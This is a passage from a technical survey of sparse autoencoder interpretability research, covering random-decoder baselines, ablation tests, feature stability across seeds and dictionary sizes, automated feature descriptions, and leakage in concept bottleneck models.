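which has length 1, respects the limit and has a cosine of about 0.6 with f. That would not count as recovery at a threshold of 0.8, but it is about thirty times the typical cosine of a random direction.

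The paper's own results for different limits support the objection. The last row is a frozen decoder whose random directions were drawn uniformly, as they were for the soft-frozen ones:

| Lowest cosine allowed | Explained variance | Probing, one unit | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
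| 1 (frozen) | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The soft-frozen decoder's editing score is poor evidence that random directions are enough, because the decoder seems to learn a good deal from small movements. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing are stable for limits between 0.80 and 0.95, but a limit of 0.95 still lets directions turn by 18 degrees, and the editing score drops most of the way to 0.5 when the decoder is fully frozen. This objection is weaker for probing, where the fully frozen decoder did slightly better than the soft-frozen ones.

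Korznikov and colleagues also suspect that ordinary SAEs barely move from their starting directions. In one SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most directions were still close to where they began. If the directions in ordinary SAEs are still close to their starting points when training ends, the resemblance to the soft-frozen decoder is a problem for ordinary SAEs too. But the paper reports the cosine similarities between current and starting directions only for the first 10% of training, and by then they were already concentrated near 0.8.

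The interpretability score depends on when a unit fires. The encoder determines this, and it trains freely in both decoder baselines, so neither is a good null for interpretability. The frozen encoder is the relevant comparison, and only about 30% of its units scored above 0.7. The small gap between 0.88 and 0.90 therefore shows that a unit can have a clear description even when its decoder direction is heavily restricted, not that random firing patterns are equally easy to describe.

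Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure separately.

### Firing rate and causal role

If a unit fires often, it is tempting to assume that it matters to the network. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, tested this on 20 SAEs of four designs. Ablating every unit separately would take too long, so they used attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients. For unit i, the score is the average of

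|fᵢ × ∂L/∂fᵢ|,

where fᵢ is the unit's strength and L measures how far the output has changed. They counted a unit as causal if its score exceeded a threshold.

Sarkar and Deka had predicted a rank correlation above 0.70 between a unit's firing rate and whether it counted as causal, but it was only 0.24, and that figure combines opposite patterns. In three of the designs the correlation was between −0.70 and −0.10, so rarely firing units were more likely to be causal, while in top-k SAEs it was +0.74. They attribute the exception to the top-k rule, which ties how often a unit fires to how strongly it fires. A unit's firing rate therefore can't be used to judge whether it is causal without knowing how the two are related in that design.

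Their null comparisons also show that a count of causal units can mislead. In a 16,384-unit SAE for Gemma-2-2B, 328 units passed the threshold, which they set to select the top 2%. With a random decoder, 225 units still passed. With a random encoder, 3,040 passed, because almost every unit fired. Sarkar and Deka infer that the trained encoder mainly keeps units off.

"Causal" has a narrow meaning in this study. On a sample of units, the gradient scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with exact activation patching, which replaces a unit's value and reruns the network, but only 0.36 with the effect of setting the unit to zero. A unit can therefore score highly and still have little effect when set to zero.

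Features that matter for one task can also look unimportant when tested on general text. Earlier researchers had identified 56 SAE features that Pythia-70M uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. On sentences from that task, the top 5% of units by gradient score included 55 of the 56. On general text, the top 5% included only 4% of them, about as many as a random 5% would.

### Deleting features that stand for one word

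In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose features that each respond to a single word and its variants, because deleting (ablating) such a feature should make the model less likely to produce that word. They ablated these features wherever they were active and measured the change in the word's logit, the number from which the model computes the word's probability. As a control, they ablated the same number of other features from the same SAE, with similar average strengths.

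In 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of model and SAE, the chosen features lowered the word's logit significantly more than the controls did, after correction for the number of tests. Cho and colleagues had picked features whose decoder directions resembled the word's embedding, which could have guaranteed this result. They therefore also compared the chosen features with others that resembled an embedding equally closely, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

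But many of the effects were small. About half of the features stood for content nouns, and ablating one of these lowered the word's logit by 0.063 on average, which reduces the word's odds by about 6% if the other logits stay the same. For numbers, the average drop was 0.522, which reduces the odds by about 41% under the same assumption. Ablating late features changed the output directly, while ablating early ones mostly disrupted the layers after them.

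Cho and colleagues also checked whether the word stayed at roughly the same rank in a provisional prediction read from the same layer. The rank was stable for 96 to 98% of features in LlamaScope, a published collection of SAEs, but for only 62 to 71% of features in GemmaScope SAEs for two Gemma-2 models. They interpret a stable rank as redundancy, meaning that other features in the layer compensate.

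If ablating a feature has no effect, that doesn't prove the network ignores it, because another unit may carry the same information. *The Dead Salmons* gives a small example. Suppose units A and B both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is on. Ablating either unit alone doesn't change the output, even though the output depends on both. Forcing A on when X is 0 reveals its role, because the output changes from 0 to 1.

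The difference in redundancy could come from the base models. The abstract by Cho and colleagues describes it as a difference between SAE families on the same base model, but in their layer-by-layer results, the LlamaScope SAEs are all for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and the others are for Gemma models or GPT-2. Comparisons within Gemma models are more convincing. On the same words, features from BatchTopK SAEs had larger effects than those from GemmaScope, which uses JumpReLU. But when only the activation function differed, JumpReLU features had larger effects than top-k ones. Cho and colleagues suspect that other details of the training explain the first result, and they advise repeating ablation tests when switching to a different kind of SAE.

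### Strongly active features against random ones

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. Linear classifiers could read violations of the Sudoku rules from these states with about 88% accuracy. But removing the directions these classifiers used from the states had about the same effect on the solutions as removing random directions.

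They then trained SAEs on the states and compared zeroing the 50 most strongly active features with zeroing 50 random ones. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| Puzzle and measure | Top 50 features | 50 random features | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.63 | −3.40 | 0.43 |
| Maze, valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 | 0.18 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract grid puzzles), correct colours | +1.27 | +1.28 | 0.94 |

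Rodrigues and Kang also trained a version of the network with a more exact gradient calculation, in case the usual approximation had prevented localised features from forming. In this version, ablating the top 50 SAE features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 29.64 points, and ablating random ones lowered it by 29.63. They conclude that the network's computation is spread across its states rather than concentrated in a few features.

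Error in the SAE's reconstruction could explain much of this more simply. As they describe the procedure, the network continues from the reconstruction, and they don't mention adding the error back. They also measure the change from the unedited network. Both ablations would then include the same reconstruction damage, which could explain why the two drops differ by only 0.01 points. Running the network from the reconstruction without zeroing any features would show how much of each drop comes from this damage.

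The study shows that strongly activated features weren't especially important in this network. It provides less evidence about whether another ranking would identify important features, and Rodrigues and Kang themselves suggest ranking features by their estimated effects.

### Selected features that beat matched controls

Hoang and colleagues did add the error back, and their results were much more favourable. They gave Gemma-2-2B four tasks whose rules appear in the prompt. For each task, they selected the SAE features that were active at the last position before the answer on at least 90% of examples, across many versions of the prompt. This left between 4 and 78 of about 65,000 features.

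They then ablated each set together, using only examples that the model had answered correctly. For comparison, they ablated 20 random sets of the same size with similar firing rates and strengths. Each cell gives the remaining accuracy in percent, first for the selected features and then for the random ones:

| Task | ReLU SAE | Top-k SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed a pattern | 95.7 / 98.3 | 65.1 / 95.7 | 64.3 / 95.8 |
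| Give the label for certain trigger words | 76.5 / 93.4 | 18.4 / 93.6 | 19.9 / 94.7 |
| Apply a rule about invented categories | 71.3 / 94.4 | 47.1 / 95.7 | 17.9 / 92.1 |
| Translate a word | 89.9 / 98.7 | 72.9 / 98.2 | 66.0 / 97.5 |

The selected features mattered more in all 12 cases. In the most extreme case, removing nine features from the top-k SAE reduced accuracy to 18.4%.

The controls can't be perfectly matched because the selected features already included almost every feature active on at least 90% of a task's examples. This probably doesn't explain gaps of more than 70 points, but it could affect the smallest gap, 2.6 points.

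These controls also don't test whether the features are specific to a task. Features that are active before almost every answer might be needed for answering in general. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) controlled for this by ablating the parts selected for a different task, mainly attention heads, larger blocks and single neurons. For heads and blocks, ablating a task's own set lowered accuracy only 0.7 or 5.4 points more than ablating another task's set, depending on the selection method. Sets of single neurons were much more specific. The same control would be useful for the features of Hoang and colleagues, some of which were selected for several tasks.

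A feature can also matter without having the same effect everywhere. Hoang and colleagues removed single features in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in all the logits. Few features pushed the logits in a consistent direction, and those involved in copying or rule-following had especially inconsistent effects. One would expect this of a copying feature, since the word it promotes depends on the text. Such a feature could still be a model variable if the context makes its effect predictable, but one couldn't use it to steer the model towards a fixed output.

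### A task with a known circuit

Null comparisons set a floor for a score. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) added a practical ceiling by comparing SAEs with features built from labels. It used a task that earlier researchers had traced through GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to," the model should continue with "Mary." Those researchers found that the network detects the repeated name and its position, then copies the other name.

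This suggests three variables, namely the repeated name, the other name and their order. For each value of a variable, Makelov and colleagues computed a supervised feature by averaging the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracting the overall average. For "Mary" as the answer, this is

u(answer = Mary) = E[a | answer = Mary] − E[a].

An activation should then be close to the overall average plus one such vector for each variable. To change the answer from Mary to another name, one subtracts Mary's vector and adds the other name's.

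The supervised features passed three tests. The model could still do the task when reconstructions from these features replaced the original activations, it did much worse when Makelov and colleagues removed those reconstructions, and editing single variables had the expected effects. They also tried other sets of variables, but none worked better. This is evidence that the three variables are close to the ones GPT-2 small uses, so the comparison is almost as informative as one with planted variables.

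Although they were trained without labels, gated and top-k SAEs came close to the ceiling set by the supervised features at separating the variables and controlling the output. This is stronger evidence than a high probing score because the edits change variables that the network is known to use.

By design, the tests don't require an SAE's features to match the directions of the supervised features. A successful edit therefore shows that the SAE's features can be used to control a variable, but not that a single feature represents it. The SAEs tended to split what seems to be one concept into many features. The successful edits also used SAEs trained on sentences from this one task. SAEs trained on general web text contained interpretable features for the task too, but that alone doesn't show that they would allow equally precise edits.

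## Repeating the training with other seeds and sizes

Ablation and steering test what a feature does in one trained dictionary. Another check is to retrain the SAE with different random starting weights or a different number of units and see which features reappear. If a feature corresponds to a variable in the data or the network, that variable is still present in the second run, and the reason for representing it still applies. A feature that exists only because of the starting weights may not reappear.

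Neither outcome is conclusive. A dictionary with too few units for all the variables may represent different real variables in each run, so a feature that doesn't return may still be correct. A feature that always returns may be an artefact of the objective, like the absorbed "animal" unit from the earlier example, and more seeds can't expose an error that all the runs share. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives both absorption and feature splitting from the properties of the best solution. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad unit with several narrower ones.

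### Same data, different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two top-k SAEs with 32,768 units each on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the starting weights. They then paired the units of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a unit as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this rule, 42% of the units were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 units on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

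Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched units only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the units in each one had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched units were easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting when it fired, but its cosine similarity to its partner in another SAE was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Their result rules out treating any one of these SAEs as complete, but it leaves open whether the shared 42% of units correspond to variables.

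Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic, reporting a consistency of about 0.80 for top-k SAEs on language-model activations. But their score is the average cosine after one-to-one matching, not the share of units above a threshold. If 60% of the units matched at 0.96 and the rest at 0.56, the average would be 0.80 even though 40% had no good match. They also tested whether agreement between runs indicates recovery of the true variables, using 16 planted variables in 8 dimensions. Agreement between runs rose with the match to the true directions, and both ended at similar values. However, the SAEs had the correct number of units, the top-k SAEs also had the correct limit on active units, and the data had no hierarchy that could have caused the same error in every run.

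### What changes the amount of agreement

Longer training makes runs agree more, and good reconstruction is weak evidence that training has gone on long enough. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples of activations from Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. With 5 million activations, reconstruction was close to the reference's, but only 2% of the features matched under a strict rule, compared with 29% with 50 million.

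A smaller share of features reappears across seeds when the dictionary is larger or when a top-k SAE has more active units. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained top-k SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds at each of three limits on active units. About 64% of the features reappeared in both other runs with 64 active units, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. Most units in the 256 runs hardly ever fired, but even among the rest, only about 16% reappeared.

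Researchers disagree about which design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with top-k, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) doesn't resolve the conflict, but it reports Paulo and Belrose's suggestion that different numbers of dead units may explain part of it.

Brzozowski and Chung re-examine the archetypal SAE, a design whose directions must be weighted averages of cluster centres in the data. Its inventors reported that it was unusually stable, but the runs they compared all began with identical decoder directions, so the distance between the dictionaries was zero before training. When Brzozowski and Chung started from random directions instead, the archetypal SAEs ended up about twice as far apart as ordinary top-k SAEs (0.35 against 0.17, where 0 means identical directions). Comparing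 seeds is informative only if the runs start in different places. This matters for published SAEs too, because every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, according to what its developers told Paulo and Belrose.

Cosine similarity can also be misleadingly high when all activations share a large average component, because directions near that average resemble each other even if they otherwise differ. In Pythia-160M, the average cosine between cluster centres fell from 0.36 to 0.002 after Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation.

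### The features that do not return

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappears across runs. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a matching feature, with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. About 8% were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens, ten times as many as in the main experiment.

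The unstable features mattered little. They fired less often than the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable feature to compensate. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned word fragments more often than those of stable features (39% against 11%).

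The paper suggests that many unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same region of the activation space. It demonstrates this with 100 planted variables in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Features for the other 80 returned almost every time. Those for the 20 returned only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the plane better than chance. Such a result supports reporting the plane but not any single direction in it. This example resembles GPT-2 only loosely, because the planted plane filled 2 of 32 dimensions, while the unstable features in GPT-2 effectively filled about 60% of the dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones.

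Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, as in the earlier work on random networks, but the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply. Agreement between seeds therefore reflects something that the language model's training produced.

### Moving features between dictionaries

If SAEs found the true variables, a large enough dictionary should contain all of them, and enlarging it further should change nothing. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). Most of their evidence comes from eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 units.

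Their first method, stitching, adds a unit from a large SAE to a small one and checks whether the reconstruction error falls. This is possible because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per unit. If the error falls, the unit carries information that the small SAE lacked. If it rises, the small SAE already represented that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the new unit has to replace the old ones it resembles. Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues treated a unit as new if its cosine similarity with every unit in the small SAE was below 0.7.

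For example, the 1,536-unit SAE had a unit for the phrase "make sure," and the closest units in the 768-unit SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding all the new units to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. Leask and colleagues moved gradually from 768 to 12,288 units by adding new units and then swapping the rest for their counterparts in larger SAEs, and on average the error fell at each step.

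Some units in the large SAEs resembled several units in the small one, as a "blue square" unit would resemble both "blue" and "square." This led to the second method, the meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on activations. A meta-SAE with 2,304 units rebuilt the 49,152 directions of a large SAE, using about four units for each. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein into a sum of units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-SAE's units were similar to those of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

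Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is privileged, because small dictionaries miss some features and large ones contain features that can be broken down further. They recommend that researchers try several sizes and choose the one that suits their task. They don't know whether canonical units exist, and they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

The evidence for incompleteness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, and it had only one unit for every 21 directions, which left no room for a separate Einstein unit. In the earlier example, the fully absorbed "dog" unit pointed halfway between "animal" and "dog." A small meta-SAE with a unit for "animal" and none for "dog" would describe this direction as "animal" and account for half of its squared length. That would show that the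 direction contains a shared part, but not that "dog" is made of other variables.

Splitting can also lower the loss without finding anything new. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a toy distribution on which a random dictionary of 1,000 units has a lower loss, counting both error and penalty, than the best dictionary of two units. In GPT-2 small, the order of the two names in the Mary and John task has only two possible values, but it was spread over at least ten units. Each unit was active on a small set of prompts with no obvious shared meaning.

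### A growing list of atoms

Peng and colleagues offer a theory in which dictionaries of different sizes should differ even though true variables exist. They call these variables atoms. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and number the atoms from the most common to the rarest. For a dictionary with m units, let T(m) be the sum of pᵢ over all atoms after the m-th. The recovery principle states that any dictionary with close to the lowest possible error recovers every atom for which

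pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C does not depend on m. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer atoms meet the condition, so larger dictionaries recover a longer and longer list that starts with the most common atoms. This fits the finding on synthetic data that SAEs recover frequent variables first. The principle assumes that the dictionary may use as many units per input as there are active atoms, and that each atom sometimes occurs without each of the others.

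Only a few atoms are guaranteed to be recovered. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition holds for i up to a constant multiple of √m. A dictionary 100 times as large would therefore guarantee recovery of only 10 times as many atoms, although SAEs did much better than this in simulations.

The theory makes three predictions:

- Many features of a small dictionary have matches in every larger one.
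- Dictionaries trained on different data share the features that are common in both.
- A large enough dictionary has units for a broad variable and for the narrower ones under it.

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions with top-k SAEs of nine sizes, doubling from 512 to 131,072 units. They trained the SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using about 90 million texts. To test the first prediction, they looked for one-to-one matches between features with a cosine of at least 0.7. In the 4,096-unit SAEs, 73% of features for one embedding model and 69% for the other had a match in all five larger SAEs. Features that fired more often were more likely to persist, at least in the larger dictionaries.

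They also repeated three of the sizes with another seed for one embedding model, Gemini:

| Units | Matched in another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At 32,768 units, changing the seed alone lost almost as many features as changing the size. At 512 units, the seed hardly mattered, so most of the loss came from the change of size.

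The second prediction also held. When trained on different text datasets, SAEs with 16,384 units shared 26 to 59% of their features. Principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, overlapped by no more than 15%.

Peng and colleagues used labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, and measured how well the best single unit detected each category. At every level of the hierarchies, average detection was best with 65,536 or 131,072 units. A broad unit for words starting with "a" disappeared as the number of units grew, then reappeared. With 512 units, one unit fired on at least 88% of the words in each of four subgroups ("ab," "ah," "ap" and "as"). With 2,048, the corresponding unit fired on all the "ah" words but only 24% of the "ab" words, while another unit combined "a" with "ab." With 131,072, a single unit again fired on at least 93% of the words in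 each subgroup.

The recovery in the largest SAEs may not be due to their size, because the limit on active units also rose, from 32 in the small SAEs to 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues used a limit of 128 at every size, the dip disappeared. They infer that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active units.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret similar findings. For example, small dictionaries lack features that larger ones have. Leask and colleagues call this incompleteness, while Peng and colleagues call it a shorter list of atoms. In the GPT-2 SAEs, 94% of features had a close match in another SAE of the same size, so the case against canonical units does not depend on differences between seeds.

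Studies disagree about what happens to mixtures as dictionaries grow. Leask and colleagues found that features in larger SAEs were often combinations of features from smaller ones, while Peng and colleagues found mixtures in the smaller SAEs that separated in the largest. The median cosine between the directions of units that detected prefixes starting with "a" fell from 0.144 with 32,768 units to 0.008 with 131,072.

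Differences in training could explain both results. The GPT-2 SAEs had a sparsity penalty and averaged about 35 to 44 active units at every size, so a larger dictionary could lower its loss by merging variables that occur together. Using fewer units than the limit doesn't lower a top-k SAE's loss. The theorem for hierarchies also assumes that the strengths of the broad and narrow variables vary separately. A single unit for "dog, including animal" then can't reconstruct every dog example exactly, so absorption increases the error.

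However, raising the limit can make features less stable in ordinary language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising it from 32 to 80 in GPT-2 lowered the share of stable features from 62% to 50%, and Lim and colleagues saw the same trend in Pythia. An embedding summarises a whole text, while the GPT-2 SAEs read activations at single tokens. Peng and colleagues name single-token activations as a natural next test, so their evidence for atoms does not yet cover them.

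Even within the embedding models, a feature that persists across sizes isn't necessarily an atom. The fully absorbed "dog" unit has a cosine of 0.71 with the true "dog" direction, just enough to count as a match. Peng and colleagues also treat the features of the 131,072-unit SAE as stand-ins for atoms when they describe mixtures in small SAEs, but a larger dictionary might split those features too.

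In Pythia, Lim and colleagues found that the features that returned most reliably across runs were those with many close neighbours in their own dictionary. They had expected isolated directions to be the most reliable. This crowding predicted stability better than firing rate did (AUROC 0.82 against 0.61), and matched features in different runs mostly fired on the same tokens. According to Peng and colleagues, related directions crowd together because they are mixtures that share an atom. If that also holds in Pythia, many of the features that return most reliably are mixtures. Nobody has yet tested this by training the same SAEs with more units to see whether the crowded features split into separate atoms.

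## Giving a feature a meaning

Even a feature that appears in every training run doesn't come with a name. Researchers can choose one by examining the inputs that activate the feature most strongly, or have a language model write one. They can also choose the names first and use labelled examples to train each unit to match its name. In each case, the name is a prediction about when the feature will be active.

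### Reading the strongest activations

The simplest method is to list the 20 or so inputs with the strongest activations and look for what they share. Suppose that a feature fires on 1,000 words in a sample of 100,000, and that someone names it "storm warnings." The table sorts the 1,000 firings by strength:

| Strength | Firings | In a storm warning |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest quarter | 250 | 240 |
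| Second quarter | 250 | 100 |
| Third quarter | 250 | 40 |
| Weakest quarter | 250 | 20 |

If the 20 strongest firings all come from storm warnings, the reader sees no counterexample, but the name is wrong for 600 of the 1,000 firings. Weak firings may matter less, so one could weight each firing by its strength. If the average strengths in the four quarters of the firings, from strongest to weakest, are 8, 4, 2 and 1, storm warnings account for about 65% of the total strength. That is more than their 40% share of the firings, but still far below their 100% share of the top 20.

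A careless test would not reveal the problem with the name either. Suppose the sample has 500 words from storm warnings, and the feature fires on 400 of them. A tester receives the 20 strongest firings and 20 random words on which it doesn't fire, and uses the name to tell them apart. Only 100 of the 99,000 words on which it doesn't fire come from storm warnings, so the tester will probably get all 40 right. If the active examples come equally from all four quarters of the firings, the tester recognises only 40% of them, and overall accuracy drops to about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

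*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) unifies 19 existing methods for testing descriptions and applies two checks to their scores. One check removes some of the inputs a concept covers, and the other adds inputs it does not cover. A useful score should fall both times, but most of the common scores failed at least one check, including those that use only strongly activating inputs and those that combine the strongest inputs with random ones. The first kind fails because it cannot penalise a name for being too broad. "Weather" and "English text" fit the 20 strongest firings as well as "storm warnings" does.

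### Having a language model write and test the description

A dictionary with tens of thousands of features is too large for people to interpret by hand, so researchers usually have a language model describe them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version of this method that also covers weak activations. The method sorts documents into bins by how strongly they activate the feature, with an extra bin for inactive ones. A language model reads ten short excerpts from across the bins, with the activating words highlighted, and writes a description of at most 20 words. The same model then uses the description to guess the bin of each of 50 documents. The score is the rank correlation between the guesses and the true bins, so a description that fits only the strongest documents scores lower.

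A model that both writes and tests a description may repeat its own misunderstanding. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models test each other's descriptions on articles that neither used to write them. The test also includes harder negatives, which are inputs where the feature doesn't fire but another feature with a similar direction does. These could expose the absorbed "animal" unit from the earlier example. Random inputs where that unit doesn't fire would rarely mention a dog. The harder negatives would include dogs because the "dog" unit has a similar direction, and the name "animals" would wrongly predict that the "animal" unit fires on them.

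A language model can also judge descriptions using a rubric. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has the model score, from 1 to 5, how consistent the activating words are and how specific the description is. It instructs the model not to reward descriptions that only give the topic of the whole sentence, and to be wary of phrases such as "important words." This catches uninformative descriptions, but the model can still judge only from the examples that someone selected.

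A language model can also write new texts from a feature's description, to check whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports two false descriptions that this test exposed. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, described one feature as "web development instructions," but texts written from that description did not activate it at all, while texts about the programming language Dart did. Another feature had the plausible description "third-person singular verbs," but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The test is good at catching descriptions that are too broad but weaker at catching ones that are too narrow, because texts about Dart would activate the feature even if it also responded to other things.

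*SAEExplainer* treats high activation on such texts as evidence of "causal validity," but high activation shows only that the texts cause the feature to fire, not that the feature affects the output.

A feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts written to activate it that actually do. In one set of features, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found eight with description scores above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero. Three of them may have scored zero because the new texts started with the words meant to activate the feature. The other five are consistent with a weakness of the usual test, which includes only a few random inputs that don't activate the feature. If a feature activates on only one storm warning in ten, those inputs will rarely include any of the other nine, so the description "storm warnings" still scores high. Conversely, most of eight randomly chosen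 features with a sensitivity of at least 0.8 and a description score of at most 0.6 looked interpretable, so a low score may be due to a poor description rather than an uninterpretable feature.

A high score on a varied test shows that the description predicts when the feature fires on that kind of text, though features of untrained networks can pass such tests too. *From Input to Output* (2026) scored descriptions of the inputs that activate a feature and of the effects of editing it. Input descriptions were most reliable at the first layer, where features often respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. The relation between a feature's inputs and its effects was clearest at layer 24, with a score of 4.28 compared with 3.94 at the first layer.

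### Units with names chosen in advance

A concept bottleneck model avoids the search for names. It is a network with a layer in which each unit has a named concept, such as "red wings," and training uses examples with labels for these concepts as well as for the final answer, such as the species of a bird. Training maximises

log q(y | z) + β Σⱼ log q(cⱼ | zⱼ),

where y is the species, z is the list of units, cⱼ is the label for concept j, and β sets how much the concepts count. The first term rewards predicting the species from all the units together, and the second rewards predicting each concept from its own unit.

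Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that this objective requires a unit to contain its concept but does not forbid it to contain anything else. The extra information is called leakage. Suppose that the "red wings" unit takes these four values equally often:

| | Short beak | Long beak |
|---|---|---|
| Red wings | 3 | 2 |
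| Other wings | −3 | −2 |

The sigmoid function converts the unit's value into a probability of red wings, which is 95% for a value of 3 and 88% for a value of 2. Both predictions are correct, so the unit has perfect concept accuracy. But the part of the network that predicts the species can also infer beak length from the same value, and the first term rewards this if beak length helps to identify species.

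Leakage also spoils interventions. People like these models because they can correct a wrong concept by hand and see how the prediction changes. To mark the wings as red, they usually set the unit to the 95th percentile of its values. In this example that value is 3, which also marks the beak as short.

The proposed repair adds a third term,

−γ Σⱼ KL( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) ),

which penalises any difference between the unit's value given the whole image x and its value given only the concept label. For a yes-or-no concept, this pulls the unit towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. A red-winged bird with a long beak then incurs a penalty for having the value 2. Training also adds random noise to each unit, which blurs any small differences that remain. To intervene, one sets the unit to the fixed value for the concept, which no longer depends on the beak.

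Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by hiding some known factors from the list of concepts. They then trained classifiers to predict the hidden factors, with and without access to the units. The table gives the percentage of uncertainty about the hidden factors that the units removed beyond what the concept labels did, followed by the accuracy on the main task:

| Model | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | CUB (birds) |
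|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5 / 100.0 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 3.8 / 77.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| Repaired, weak penalty | 2.5 / 100.0 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
| Repaired, strong penalty | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

Shapes3D, the dataset of artificial scenes, gives the clearest evidence of leakage. The task was to name an object's shape, and the concepts were its colour and size, which barely predict shape. The concept bottleneck model still got every shape right, so its units must have carried information about shape, even though they also predicted colour and size perfectly. With a strong penalty, accuracy fell to 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four shapes, as it should for a network that uses only colour and size.

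The weakly repaired model also named every shape correctly, so it still leaked. The leakage score did not reflect this because the hidden factors were the floor and wall colours, not the shape. Even the strong penalty barely reduced leakage on photographs, and the differences on birds are about as large as the margins of error. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely remains hard for highly varied data. The argument that concept bottleneck models allow leakage is therefore much better supported than the claim that the repair stops it.

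Interventions, which correct concepts by hand, helped most in the repaired models with weak or medium penalties, except on a dataset of animals, where every model leaked little and all did about equally well. In the ordinary concept bottleneck model, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error on datasets where the concepts are informative.

### One concept spread over many units

People who name features from a list, whether they write it before or after training, assume that each concept has one unit, but some concepts don't. Suppose a network stores the days of the week as seven points on a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees and each following day about 51 degrees further round. Four units, one for each direction along the two axes, can rebuild every day exactly with at most two active at a time. But the unit that points towards Monday also fires on Tuesday and Sunday, at 0.62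 of its strength on Monday, so no day of the week is a good name for it.

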